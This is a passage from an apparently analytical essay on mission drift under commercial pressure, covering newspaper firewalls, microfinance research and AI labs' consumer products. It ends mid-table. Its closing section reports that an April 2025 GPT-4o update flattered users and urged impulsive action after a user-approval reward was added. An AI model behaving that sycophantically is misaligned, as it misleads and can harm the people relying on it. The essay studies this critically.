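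The company said it sought release from the safeguards because print sales and advertising were falling, the pandemic had made things worse, and rival papers did not have to pay for similar ones. The Times titles were nevertheless profitable by then. The Competition and Markets Authority found that release would significantly improve News UK's finances and help it adapt.

Ofcom expected the owner to have more opportunity to influence the papers, but thought release was unlikely to harm the public interest. It reasoned that readers paid for accurate journalism, so inaccuracy would cost the company money. In its 2021 survey, 74 per cent of the titles' regular readers rated them accurate. Ofcom did not think the same incentive necessarily protected an editor's freedom to disagree with the owner. There it relied on the range of other news available, since the two papers had only 0.69 per cent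 of the country's news consumption across all media. Those other sources give the public alternatives, but they do little to protect an editor at either paper.

Five of the six independent directors, including Grabiner and Hill, supported abolishing their own roles. They wrote to the government that technology had made the undertakings "no longer relevant" and that the editors' contracts were the best place for guarantees of independence. Both editors also supported the change. Five of the six responses to the two public consultations opposed it, and some questioned whether the financial motive was convincing.

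In DCMS's *Media Update* (2022), the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, announced that Murdoch's legal undertakings at the Times and Sunday Times were no longer appropriate or necessary because circumstances had changed. Within a month, 17 directors of the papers' holding company had resigned, leaving only the chief executive and the chief financial officer (Tobitt, 2022, *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end*).

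News UK offered to write similar promises into the editors' contracts and to set up a committee of at least three people to settle disputes. Ofcom pointed out that the company could change the contracts or dissolve the committee. Only the editor could enforce a contract, and the public might never hear about a breach. Ofcom suggested that the government could make the new safeguards binding, but the government released the company from all its obligations.

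### Whether advertisers get favourable coverage

Advertisers also want things from newspapers, though they can't appoint the editor. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, the economists Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) tested whether advertisers get what they want. They collected mentions of mutual funds, which pool small investors' money, in three American personal finance magazines and two national newspapers from 1997 to 2002. Funds suit this test because their fees and past returns are public, so a researcher can tell fairly well which ones deserved a recommendation.

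For each publication they estimated

chance of a favourable mention = *α* + *γ* × (past advertising there) + *β* × (the fund's other features),

where past advertising means what the fund's parent company had spent in that publication over the previous year. The other features include the fund's fees, returns and size, and how much its parent advertised elsewhere. If editors ignore advertisers, *γ* should be zero. The last column of the table shows how many of the model's predicted recommendations changed when the researchers removed the influence of advertising.

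| Publication | Share of advertising income from mutual funds | Did favourable mentions follow advertising? | Predicted recommendations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Yes | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes | 22% |
| Money | 15% | Yes | 8.5% |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No | – |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No | – |

Editors at all three magazines had publicly denied in 1996 that advertisers had any influence. They may have believed it, since the bias could be unconscious. The researchers found a significant effect only for praise of advertisers' funds. If the explanation were that fund companies advertise where readers already like their products, the magazines should have printed more criticism of those funds too. Companies that had recently begun to advertise in Money were also more likely to appear on its annual list of 100 recommended funds. Reuter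 and Zitzewitz think the advertising probably caused the mentions, but say they cannot completely rule out other explanations.

The newspapers may have had better firewalls, but they also had much less to lose. The result fits Pfeffer and Salancik's prediction that people gain influence over an organisation as it comes to depend on them. The Wall Street Journal is also a weak comparison, because the column the researchers studied mostly reported news about funds and rarely recommended them.

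Newspapers can also favour advertisers when enough money is at stake, and they depend more on advertising from car makers than from fund companies. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car makers that advertised with them more often. Readers want to know about such defects, but manufacturers would rather avoid the publicity. The bias was smaller where newspapers competed for readers and larger where they faced more competition from online advertising.

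The harm to readers differed greatly between the two studies. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that the funds that advertising pushed onto the lists performed about as well as those it pushed off, so readers lost little. Beattie and his colleagues found suggestive evidence that weaker coverage of recalls led to more road deaths. A lab that let a large customer influence its safety tests could likewise do almost no damage or a great deal, depending on what the tests would have found.

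Managers can also weaken the firewall between a newsroom and its advertisers. Mark Willes, who came to the Los Angeles Times' parent company from the food business, wanted the newsroom and the advertising department to work more closely. In October 1999 the paper published a special issue of its Sunday magazine about the Staples Center, a new sports arena. Its writers did not know that the paper had agreed to share the issue's profits with the arena.

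More than 300 journalists signed a protest when they found out, and Otis Chandler, a former publisher whose family had long controlled the paper, condemned the deal in a message to the newsroom. The publisher, Kathryn Downing, apologised. The paper printed a long investigation by its own media critic and adopted stricter rules. In 2000 its parent company was sold, and Willes and Downing left.

The paper's own managers had agreed to the deal, and the arena had not forced it on them. The journalists won because the story embarrassed those managers in front of readers and other newspapers. Lab staff might find this harder to repeat if proving that something was wrong meant revealing confidential research.

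### The Wall Street Journal after 2007

Murdoch's purchase of the Wall Street Journal let researchers measure how a serious newspaper changed under a new owner. *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) recorded every front-page story and unsigned editorial in the Journal and the New York Times on weekdays in 2007 and 2008, and in three months of 2004. Six people sorted them by whether they mentioned politics, including public policy, the courts and election campaigns. The table gives the percentage that did, before and after the Journal's owners agreed to sell in August 2007.

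| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Journal, front page | 29.86 | 47.14 |
| New York Times, front page | 59.83 | 66.59 |
| Journal, editorials | 78.86 | 86.83 |
| New York Times, editorials | 81.89 | 87.62 |

Both papers printed more politics, partly because 2008 was an election year. Archer and Clinton therefore subtracted one paper's change from the other's:

(47.14 − 29.86) − (66.59 − 59.83) = 17.28 − 6.76 = 10.52 percentage points.

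The gap narrowed by about as much with all campaign stories excluded, and the Journal's front page also changed much more than those of USA Today and the Washington Post. Murdoch's News Corp did not take over until December 2007, so the "after" period includes four months under the old owners. If the change began with the takeover, the true effect was probably larger.

Editorials changed by about the same amount at both papers. This is weak evidence about whether a firewall protected the opinion pages, because most editorials were already about politics and the researchers did not measure which side the editorials took.

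Pew Research Center (2011) measured how much of the Journal's front page went to different subjects. Business, which Pew describes as the paper's core mission under its previous owners, fell from 30 per cent in 2007 to 20 per cent in the first half of 2011. It had risen to 32 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis. Coverage of government rose from 3 to 8 per cent and lifestyle from 4 to 6 per cent.

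Murdoch, the Journal's new owner, may simply have wanted a more general newspaper, though the change looks like mission drift. He openly intended to compete with the New York Times, and in the year after the purchase the Journal's sales held steady while the Times's fell by 3.58 per cent. Neither count shows that the reporting got worse.

The Journal's sellers had largely copied the firewall at The Times, so a special committee had to approve any change of the paper's top editors. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from Murdoch, the new owner, and the committee learned of it only after he had agreed to go. Murdoch replaced him with Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times. The firewall at The Times had likewise failed to prevent Evans from being pressured into resigning 26 years earlier.

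### The Washington Post under Jeff Bezos

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013. The paper had no independent directors who could veto his decisions. American newspapers usually let the owner decide what positions the opinion pages take, while an informal rule bars the owner from interfering in news coverage.

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing a candidate, after its opinion staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. He said endorsements made readers think the paper was biased. Critics suspected him of protecting Amazon and his rocket company, Blue Origin, which both sell to the government. He denied it. In February 2025 he ordered the opinion section to promote personal liberties and free markets, and its editor resigned (Common Dreams' *WaPo Opinion Editor Resigns After Bezos Orders Focus on Defending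 'Free Markets'* (2025)). The paper lost hundreds of thousands of subscribers over the two decisions, according to Aaj News' *Washington Post publisher Will Lewis departs, following mass layoffs*.

These decisions broke no formal rule, and readers who cancelled their subscriptions could not make Bezos reverse them. Ofcom argued that losing sales disciplines an owner, but this works badly when the owner can afford the loss. But the Post's newsroom could not afford it so easily. The paper had been losing tens of millions of dollars a year, and at one point $100 million, according to Michigan Public (2026).

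In February 2026 Bezos had the Post cut a third of its workforce (Folkenflik (2026), in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce*). The paper closed its sports section, dismissed its photographers, and greatly reduced its coverage of Washington and of other countries. The executive editor, Matt Murray, called this a "strategic reset" that the paper needed to compete in the age of AI. Marty Baron, who had edited the Post during Bezos's first years as owner, called it self-inflicted "brand destruction" (Bauder (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post*).

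The publisher, Will Lewis, resigned three days later, and the chief financial officer, Jeff D'Onofrio, took over temporarily. He got the job permanently in September (Chitwood, 2026, *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO*).

The cuts don't prove that Bezos wanted to influence the news, since many newspapers without a billionaire owner have made similar ones. But they changed what the Post could report more than any instruction about a single story would have.

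Bezos has not got his way on everything. Adam O'Neal, who had remade the opinion section to suit the new policy, announced in July 2026 that he would leave after only a year, reportedly surprising the paper's leaders (Wulfsohn, *Washington Post opinion editor to exit paper after just one year*, 2026). In August an arbitrator ordered the Post to rehire Karen Attiah, a columnist it had fired over social media posts about the conservative activist Charlie Kirk (Raw Story, *Bezo's WaPo humiliated as it's ordered to rehire columnist*, 2026). The arbitrator had no say over the section's policy or the size of the newsroom.

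### Why it is easier to keep out advertisers than owners

A newspaper's owner often has a good reason to keep advertisers from influencing the news. Readers may stop trusting a paper that favours its advertisers, and an owner with many advertisers can risk offending one. Managers will usually enforce a firewall when it protects the owner's interests in this way. The firewall becomes weaker when a few advertisers provide much of the income, as at the personal finance magazines, or when managers themselves want a deal it would block, as in Los Angeles.

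Rules that restrain the owner lack this support. No rule took control of the budget away from Murdoch or Bezos, so both could use it. Murdoch could also ask an editor to resign instead of dismissing them, and eventually ask the government to remove the rules. These methods worked even though the 1981 conditions were unusually strict.

Owners had to give way when they needed someone else's consent. In 2013 the independent directors delayed two appointments for nine months by withholding their consent. In 1982 the same body had waited for a complaint, which Evans never made. A lab's safety team has similar power to the directors in 2013 if a model cannot go on sale until the team approves it. If the team can only object after managers have set a launch date, it has to take the risk of complaining, which Evans declined to take.

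Even a veto depends on the people who hold it. The directors of The Times eventually agreed that their powers should end, and a minister who had to consider the whole news market let the company end those powers. Some AI labs have trusts and safety committees that are meant to be harder to remove.

A veto over appointments or releases also doesn't protect a team's budget. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, reportedly got only a small part of the computing power it had been promised. A firewall that covered the budget would have given someone outside management the right to see how much computing power the team received and to make OpenAI provide the rest.

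## Commercial income and mission drift in nonprofits and social enterprises

Newspapers provide too few well-documented cases of commercial pressure to show how often it changes an organisation's purpose. Microfinance, which offers small loans to poor people, provides thousands of cases. Until the late 1980s, most microfinance lenders were charities funded by donations. Many have since tried to cover their costs with the interest they charge, and some have become companies with shareholders. *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance* (Reichert, 2016) reports that microfinance lenders had more than 204 million clients by the end of 2012.

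If Santos and colleagues are right, these lenders should drift less than most hybrid organisations, because their borrowers are also the people they exist to help.

### Telling drift from cross-subsidy

Researchers usually measure mission drift in microfinance by a lender's average loan size. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so a rising average suggests that the lender is moving towards richer clients. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, argue that this measure can mislead. The average also rises when clients repay their first loans and qualify for larger ones, or when a lender takes on richer clients and uses the profit to reach more poor ones. They count lending to richer clients as drift only if it crowds out the poor.

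Suppose a lender with 500 poor clients who borrow $100 each adds 200 richer clients who borrow $1,000 each. What happens next depends on how the lender uses the profit.

| | Poor clients | Richer clients | Total lent | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 0 | $50,000 | $100 |
| Profit pays for more poor clients | 1,500 | 200 | $350,000 | about $206 |
| Richer clients crowd out poor ones | 300 | 200 | $230,000 | $460 |

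The average loan more than doubles either way. The share of clients who are poor would also be misleading, because it falls from 100 to 88 per cent in the middle row even though the lender now helps three times as many poor people. An observer has to count the poor clients before and after, and few lenders publish the figures needed to do this. Even a fall in the number of poor clients would prove little if, say, a donor had withdrawn a large grant in the same year.

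Armendáriz and Szafarz also worked out when a well-meaning lender would abandon the poor. In a simplified version of their model, the lender tries to make

*N*₁ + *δN*₂

as large as possible while spending no more than its budget, *K*:

*c*₁*N*₁ + *c*₂*N*₂ = *K*.

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of poor and richer clients, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the net costs of serving one client in each group. The weight *δ* runs from 0, for a lender that places no value on helping richer clients, to 1, for a lender that values both groups equally.

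A lender with a $10,000 budget can serve 200 poor clients at $50 each or 500 richer ones at $20 each. If each richer client counts as *δ* = 0.3 of a poor one, the 500 count as only 150, so the lender serves the poor. If *δ* is 0.5, they count as 250, and the lender serves only richer clients. The switch comes where *c*₂ = *δc*₁, which here means a *δ* of 0.4. But if each richer client earned the lender $20 instead of costing it $20, 200 of them would pay for 80 more poor clients, so even a lender that cared only about the poor would want richer clients.

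The lender in this model isn't greedy. It drifts because it counts richer clients towards its mission and finds them cheaper to help.

Loan size also depends on geography. Poor clients cost more to reach where they live far apart, and people in Latin America earned on average almost three times as much as people in South Asia. A Latin American lender may therefore make larger loans than a Bangladeshi one without having shifted away from poorer clients.

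### What happened to lenders that sought profits

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007) compared three ways of lending in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, a study of 124 lenders in 49 countries. All the lenders wanted to cover their own costs. In individual lending, the lender makes an ordinary contract with each borrower. In a solidarity group, three to ten borrowers answer for one another's loans. In a village bank, all the borrowers at a branch form one large group that partly runs itself.

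| | Village banks | Solidarity groups | Individual lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders in the sample | 20 | 48 | 56 |
| Average loan | $149 | $431 | $1,220 |
| Women among borrowers | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Subsidy as a share of funding | over a third | 28% | 11% |
| Average return on assets | −8% | −5% | 1% |

The village banks reached the poorest people and lost the most money. Only the individual lenders were profitable on average, and they made by far the largest loans. Critics of commercial microfinance had expected this trade-off.

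But the pattern differed within each group. Individual lenders that covered their costs made smaller loans than those that did not, and lent to more women. Larger individual lenders and larger solidarity lenders made larger loans and lent to fewer women than smaller lenders of the same type. Size was therefore more consistently associated with signs of drift than profit was. Cull and colleagues had only one observation for each lender, so they were comparing different lenders rather than tracking changes within each one, which they admit is "not ideal" for studying drift.

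*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) tracked 379 lenders in 74 countries, using several years of figures that rating agencies had collected on each. It found no drift in the industry as a whole between 1998 and 2008. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average incomes in developing countries almost doubled over the period. Lenders did not move towards cities or individual contracts, but they did report a weaker preference for lending to women.

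An industry average can hide one lender's move towards richer clients if another lender moved away from them, or if lenders that made small loans joined the sample later. Mersland and Strøm also relied mainly on loan size, so Armendáriz and Szafarz's objection applies to their results too. Neither a rising average nor a steady one settles whether any lender crowded out the poor.

Mersland and Strøm did find that lenders made larger loans when their profit per client rose, which supports the critics. Higher costs per client also went with larger loans, and this relationship was about one and a half times as strong. If a visit to a borrower costs $30, that is 30 per cent of a $100 loan but only 3 per cent of a $1,000 loan, so a lender with expensive visits has good reason to make larger loans. In an earlier case study that Mersland and Strøm describe, a Bangladeshi lender halved the time its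 officers spent with each group and increased its lending to the poor.

Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, warned that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. Mersland and Strøm think he overlooked falling costs, because a lender that becomes more efficient can earn more and still make small loans.

In the journal version of his research, Reichert (2018) pooled 623 findings from 61 studies. Studies were more likely to report a trade-off between social and financial goals when they measured how poor the clients were, what the services cost or how efficient the lender was. Studies that measured profitability or lending to women were no more likely than others to find one. The trade-offs became milder as the industry matured. Development journals also published more evidence of trade-offs than other journals did.

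These results are compatible if whom a lender serves depends mostly on its original design and less on its later pursuit of profit.

### Compartamos, from charity to listed bank

The best-known accusation of drift in microfinance concerns Compartamos. It started in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent small sums to groups of poor women. In 2000 it moved its lending into a for-profit finance company, which became a bank in 2006 and sold shares on the stock exchange in April 2007. Mersland and Strøm write that the sale made a handful of people a fortune of $450 million, but some of the money went to the founding charity and to development organisations that had invested early.

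Compartamos's loans were smaller than Grameen Bank's relative to average income, although their dollar size suggests that Compartamos had drifted a long way from its mission. Armendáriz and Szafarz put its average loan in 2007 at $450, compared with $79 at Grameen. They give average incomes of $14,500 in Mexico and $1,400 in Bangladesh, so the Compartamos loan was about 3 per cent of a year's average income and the Grameen loan almost 6 per cent.

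The more serious criticism was about the interest Compartamos charged. Yunus complained that microcredit was meant to fight moneylenders, not to become another form of moneylending. Compartamos's annual income from its loans was about 68 per cent of their value, a rough measure of the interest its clients paid. Among the world's ten largest lenders, the four that named poverty reduction as their main mission averaged about 17 per cent.

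Defenders of commercial lending replied that microfinance needed investors' money to reach everyone who wanted a loan, and that investors would provide it only if they saw profits. In *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) think this argument greatly weakened Yunus's criticism of for-profit lenders. The argument is reasonable while high interest rates fund expansion, but it justifies those rates less well once they fund dividends.

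Compartamos also faced little competition, so its borrowers could not easily go elsewhere. Armendáriz and Szafarz suggest that any measure of drift should include interest rates and competition as well as loan size. A lender could pass their own test by keeping all of its poor clients, whatever interest rate it charged them.

This weakens the case for choosing customers who are also the people the mission serves. Selling to those people discourages an organisation from neglecting them but does not stop it from exploiting them, particularly when they have no alternative. A company that sells chatbots to lonely people could likewise keep serving them while making its product harder to give up.

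Compartamos may not be typical. Mersland and Strøm cite a 2004 study of 39 charities that became regulated financial institutions, which found that their finances improved and they kept to their mission. But *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012), which used data on 1,558 lenders over 15 years, found that a lender's for-profit status and type of legal charter affected whom it reached.

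### Separate teams that have to negotiate

Unlike microfinance lenders, which have one kind of customer to please, enterprises that employ people shut out of the job market have to satisfy both the workers they aim to help and the customers who buy what those workers make. In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) studied French enterprises of this sort using data from 2003 to 2007. They asked whether it helped when founders heavily emphasized the social mission from the beginning, which they call social imprinting.

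Enterprises founded with a strong emphasis on the mission got better social results directly, but they were also less productive, which made their social results worse.

A hypothetical recycling firm hires people who have been out of work for years and prepares them for ordinary jobs. Its founder gives every worker an afternoon of coaching each week, which helps ten more of them find jobs each year. But the coaching also leaves less time for sorting waste, so the firm loses a contract, hires fewer people, and four fewer find jobs. The net gain is six. If the firm had lost three such contracts, the coaching would have reduced the number of people who found jobs.

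The founder cannot solve this problem by caring more about the mission. Battilana and colleagues compared several enterprises and found that one effective approach was to make different groups responsible for the social and the commercial work, and to give them "spaces of negotiation" to discuss the trade-offs. In the recycling firm, the job coaches and the foremen might meet every Monday to agree who will leave the sorting line for training that week. A busy foreman would probably put off the training if there were no separate coaches, and could still cancel a session whenever an order was late if the two groups had no regular meeting.

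Unlike an editorial firewall, Battilana and colleagues' solution brings the two sides together, but neither can give orders to the other. The evidence for this solution comes from comparing cases, so it is more tentative than their finding about productivity.

### Ten years at Digital Divide Data

Wendy Smith and Marya Besharov's *Bowing before Dual Gods* (2019) follows one social enterprise, Digital Divide Data, through its first ten years. It started in Cambodia in 2001, hiring disadvantaged young people to digitize paper documents for paying clients and helping these workers continue their education.

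Its leaders repeatedly changed what they meant by the social mission and how they ran the business. Smith and Besharov give two reasons why both goals survived. The leaders believed that the goals conflicted but also depended on each other, so they did not expect to settle the conflict for good. The company also had what Smith and Besharov call guardrails, meaning formal structures, expert leaders and outside relationships attached to each goal. For example, a board member who knows about job training can object if managers start to hire only people who already type well, and one who knows about finance can object if the wage bill grows faster than sales.

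By this account, an organisation can change course often without drifting, as long as someone with influence notices when it has gone too far in either direction. But the study covers only Digital Divide Data, which succeeded, so it cannot show how many organisations had similar guardrails and failed.

### Is drift always a bad thing?

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders see between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for, rather than as a shift of effort. This definition can apply to any organisation, including ordinary companies.

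In their theory, drift begins when an organisation has to deal with people who want different things from it, which tempts its leaders to act out of character. Outsiders then ask whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding sensibly to a changing world, and the two answers can differ. When Disney, known for family films, released *Trenchcoat*, a film with adult themes, in the early 1980s, critics thought it did not suit the company. But a company that never departs from its image can fail to adapt, as Blockbuster did when it recommitted to renting films from shops while Netflix was building a business that replaced those shops.

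Grimes and colleagues also predict a U-shaped relationship between spare money and mission drift. An organisation with very little to spare has to do what its funders want, while one with a great deal can indulge its leaders' pet projects. Organisations in the middle have the most reason to concentrate on what they already do. Grimes and colleagues' example of a rich organisation is America Online, whose high share price allowed it to attempt to buy Time Warner for $165 billion.

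This theory is flawed because it makes drift depend on what outsiders notice. By Grimes and colleagues' definition, OpenAI's reported failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power became drift only when the public found out. An organisation could also end its drift through advertising, without changing what it does.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues replied with a different objection, that many organisations have more than one mission. If an organisation keeps its missions in separate departments, the same decision may look like drift to one department's supporters and progress to another's. Other organisations combine their missions so that each is supposed to advance the other, and outsiders may be unable to say what would count as drift. In their example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more scientific research may be neglecting its products or investing in better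 ones.

They also disagree about whether people who want different things cause an organisation to drift. Grimes and colleagues expect them to, but Varendh-Mansson and colleagues think an organisation with several missions needs such people, because each group defends the mission it cares about. This fits what Smith and Besharov saw in Cambodia. Grimes and colleagues also expect outsiders to be more forgiving of a change that looks deliberate, whereas their critics expect them to punish it more, since nobody can excuse it as an accident. Both articles are theoretical, so neither settles these disagreements.

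Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models and the revenue to build them, which gives it a combined mission in this sense. Almost any successful product can therefore count as part of the mission. The argument would be easier to check if the company said in advance what would persuade it that a product was harming its safety work.

### What recent surveys of nonprofits found

Michael Meyer's *Breaking Good?* (2025) reviews three decades of research on nonprofits that behave more like businesses. The early work was mostly gloomy, mostly American, and based on small numbers of cases. Four larger studies he describes, all published since 2018, are more encouraging.

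Researchers surveyed the directors of more than 400 nonprofits in Flanders and found no relationship between the share of income from sales and how much the organisations did to provide services, speak up for people, build communities or involve citizens. Nonprofits that used more management tools, such as performance measurement, did more of all four. In a Swiss survey of 521 nonprofits, those with a clearer strategy reported better performance and less mission drift. Those under more coercive pressure, usually demands from funders or the state, reported more drift.

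Meyer finds it unsurprising that strategy helps, because an organisation can only be faithful to a mission it has clearly worked out. But San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits that had a strategic plan in 2005 responded less to the needs of their communities, although they were also less likely to become insolvent over the next ten years. Selling things also tends to reduce donations, but only slightly.

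The surveys mostly record what executives say about their own organisations, and executives may not notice drift or want to admit it. Meyer notes that staff and volunteers could see things differently. The evidence about AI labs has the opposite bias, because much of it comes from people who resigned. If the directors of AI labs were surveyed, their answers might well be as positive as those in the Flemish survey.

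The Swiss result fits Weisbrod's concern about where a nonprofit's money comes from, but the Flemish result gives little support to the idea that sales are especially harmful. Mission drift may depend more on whether the people providing the money can make demands than on whether they are customers.

### Which findings could apply to AI labs

Armendáriz and Szafarz's test is the easiest to apply to an AI lab. The test is whether safety researchers have lost chips, colleagues or testing time. Growth in entertainment from a tenth of the lab's revenue to half would not prove drift, just as a rising average loan does not prove it in microfinance.

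Their model also suggests that a broad mission is easier to drift from. OpenAI's stated aim is to benefit humanity as a whole, so it can count every satisfied ChatGPT user towards its purpose, much as a lender with a high *δ* counts its richer clients. Users are plentiful, and pleasing them is easier than preventing a disaster. A lab whose only mission was to prevent disasters would have to judge a chatbot by the money it raised for that work.

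Mersland and Strøm's finding about costs may partly apply to AI labs. If a lab could run a month's safety tests in a week, its managers would have less reason to skip them when a rival was about to release a model. But a microfinance lender that cuts its costs can make small loans profitable, whereas cheaper safety tests bring in no revenue by themselves. The lab could just as well spend the savings on making its next model more capable.

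A lab could easily copy the French enterprises by giving its safety and product teams a regular meeting to argue about release dates. The meeting's effect would depend on what the safety team could withhold. The French state helps fund these enterprises because of the people they employ, so their managers cannot ignore the job coaches. Customers and investors rarely pay a lab for tests they never see. The lab's safety team would probably need the power to delay a release before the product team had to bargain with it.

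Investors make these findings harder to apply to an AI lab. The lenders that Cull and colleagues studied got more than 20 per cent of their funding from subsidies on average, often from donors willing to lose money for the mission, while a lab's shareholders expect a return. The nonprofits in Meyer's surveys could not pay profits to owners, so the harmless effect of sales in Flanders is weak evidence about a company that has sold shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

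The labs are also far larger than the organisations in these studies, and they don't fit neatly into Grimes and colleagues' U-shape. OpenAI has enough cash to fund many pet projects, but it is spending that cash quickly and has struggled to raise more. It may therefore face both the temptations of a rich organisation and the pressures of a poor one.

Some economists have argued that when microfinance lenders compete for the same clients, they lose the profits on richer borrowers that used to pay for loans to the poorest. A price war between AI labs could likewise remove the surplus that pays for safety research. Mersland and Strøm doubted that this was happening in microfinance, because the number of borrowers at the lenders they studied was growing by 44 per cent a year and there were plenty of new clients. The AI market is also growing quickly, but labs also compete to have the best model,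 and having more customers doesn't reduce that competition.

The biggest difference is that a microfinance lender can count its poor clients, even if it rarely publishes the number, while a lab cannot count the disasters it has prevented. The lab's staff may also disagree about which work prevents them. Microfinance researchers needed about ten years of data to decide whether their industry was drifting. A lender that discovered it had neglected the poor could start lending to them again, but a lab might learn that it had done too little testing only after one of its models had caused serious harm.

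## What consumer products have done to safety decisions at AI labs

AI labs have released consumer products and dealt with their faults only afterwards. These cases, which critics often cite as proof that entertainment and advertising damage a lab's mission, could support three different claims. The first is that a product harmed people. The second is that it took chips, staff or testing time from work on severe risks, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that escape human control. The third is that it changed a lab's decision about those risks, for example by giving the lab a reason to release a dangerous model early.

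A lab that promises to benefit humanity can't dismiss harm to its users. But such harm doesn't show that the lab has neglected severe risks, because a product can hurt users without taking any staff away from work on those risks.

### Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024, and released an app with a video feed on 30 September 2025. Staff tried the app shortly before its release and had differing opinions, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). Some thought that an app built around engagement would hurt OpenAI's reputation. Others worried about letting people make AI-generated videos, even with safeguards.

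*OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* (Zeff, 2025, TechCrunch) reports that several OpenAI researchers publicly voiced doubts about Sora. John Hallman, who works on the first stage of model training, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary", though he thought the Sora team had done its best. Boaz Barak, who is also a Harvard professor, said it was too early for the company to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of other social media. Neither said that Sora had taken anything away from safety research.

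Altman replied that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and recalled that people had also asked "who needs this and where is AGI" when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT later earned billions of dollars, which was a fair reason to try another consumer product but not evidence about how Sora would affect research.

OpenAI made unusually specific promises about the Sora app. In its launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it said that it was not optimising the feed for time spent and would regularly ask users about their wellbeing. It also promised daily limits for teenagers, parental controls and more human moderators. Its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing power. Altman went further in *Sora 2*, a post on his own blog, writing that most users, looking back over six months, should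 feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would close the service if it could not achieve this.

The safeguards had gaps, and users made tasteless videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate complained and OpenAI removed his likeness. Zeff noted that the app showed changing emojis whenever someone liked a video, which seemed designed to hold attention. BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' effects on human rights, republished a critic's charge that OpenAI had made it normal for people to doubt what they see, including footage of wars.

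Sora was popular only briefly. It reached about a million users soon after the launch, then fell below 500,000. Jin and Toonkel report that it was losing roughly $1 million a day. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion article, says that it cost $15 million a day to run and earned only $1.4 million in total. Over the 175 days from the launch to the announcement of its closure, these figures give

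$1 million × 175 = $175 million, or $15 million × 175 = about $2.6 billion.

Both can be right only if Sora earned about $14 million a day, a rate equal to more than a third of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The Journal's figure is more believable. PetaPixel's revenue figure may also be too low, because most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. None of these reports suggests that Sora ever produced a surplus.

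Sora came closest to covering its costs in December 2025, when Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. The investment would have covered almost three years of Sora's losses at the Journal's rate, but it never went through. According to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, Disney's staff were working with OpenAI on a Sora project half an hour before they learned that Sora was closing.

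The stronger complaint about Sora is that it took chips from other teams. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its chips. Some were surprised by how many Sora's team got, since video tools earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the app left other teams with less computing power. This is good evidence that an entertainment product took resources from other work at a lab, but neither report says whether safety researchers were among those who lost computing power.

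OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the app stopped working on 26 April. The company was about to finish a new model, code-named Spud, and wanted chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. It also cancelled training of a new video model after working out the cost. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told staff the week before to pause all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Only seven weeks earlier, she had praised Sora in an interview and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT (Heath, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*).

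OpenAI appears to have dropped Sora, which earned little, in favour of products it expected to earn more. The company's spokeswoman said it was putting its computing power where it "drives the most long-term economic value". Sora closed almost exactly when Altman's six-month test of users' satisfaction was due, but OpenAI did not give that test as the reason. A defender could still say that the closure served the mission, because OpenAI gave up a toy to concentrate on more useful things and moved the Sora team to research for robotics.

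Sora's closure also suggests that it was not the main thing keeping chips from safety teams, since the freed chips were reportedly meant for coding and business products. The case supports the claim about harm, mostly to people whose likenesses others used, and shows that a product can take chips from other teams. It provides no evidence that Sora changed a decision on severe risks.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

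ChatGPT is a clearer case of a product changing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers during training. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. With two signals, the score might be

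score = *w* × (main signal) + (1 − *w*) × (user approval),

where *w* is the weight on the main signal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Main signal | User approval | Score when *w* = 0.8 | Score when *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
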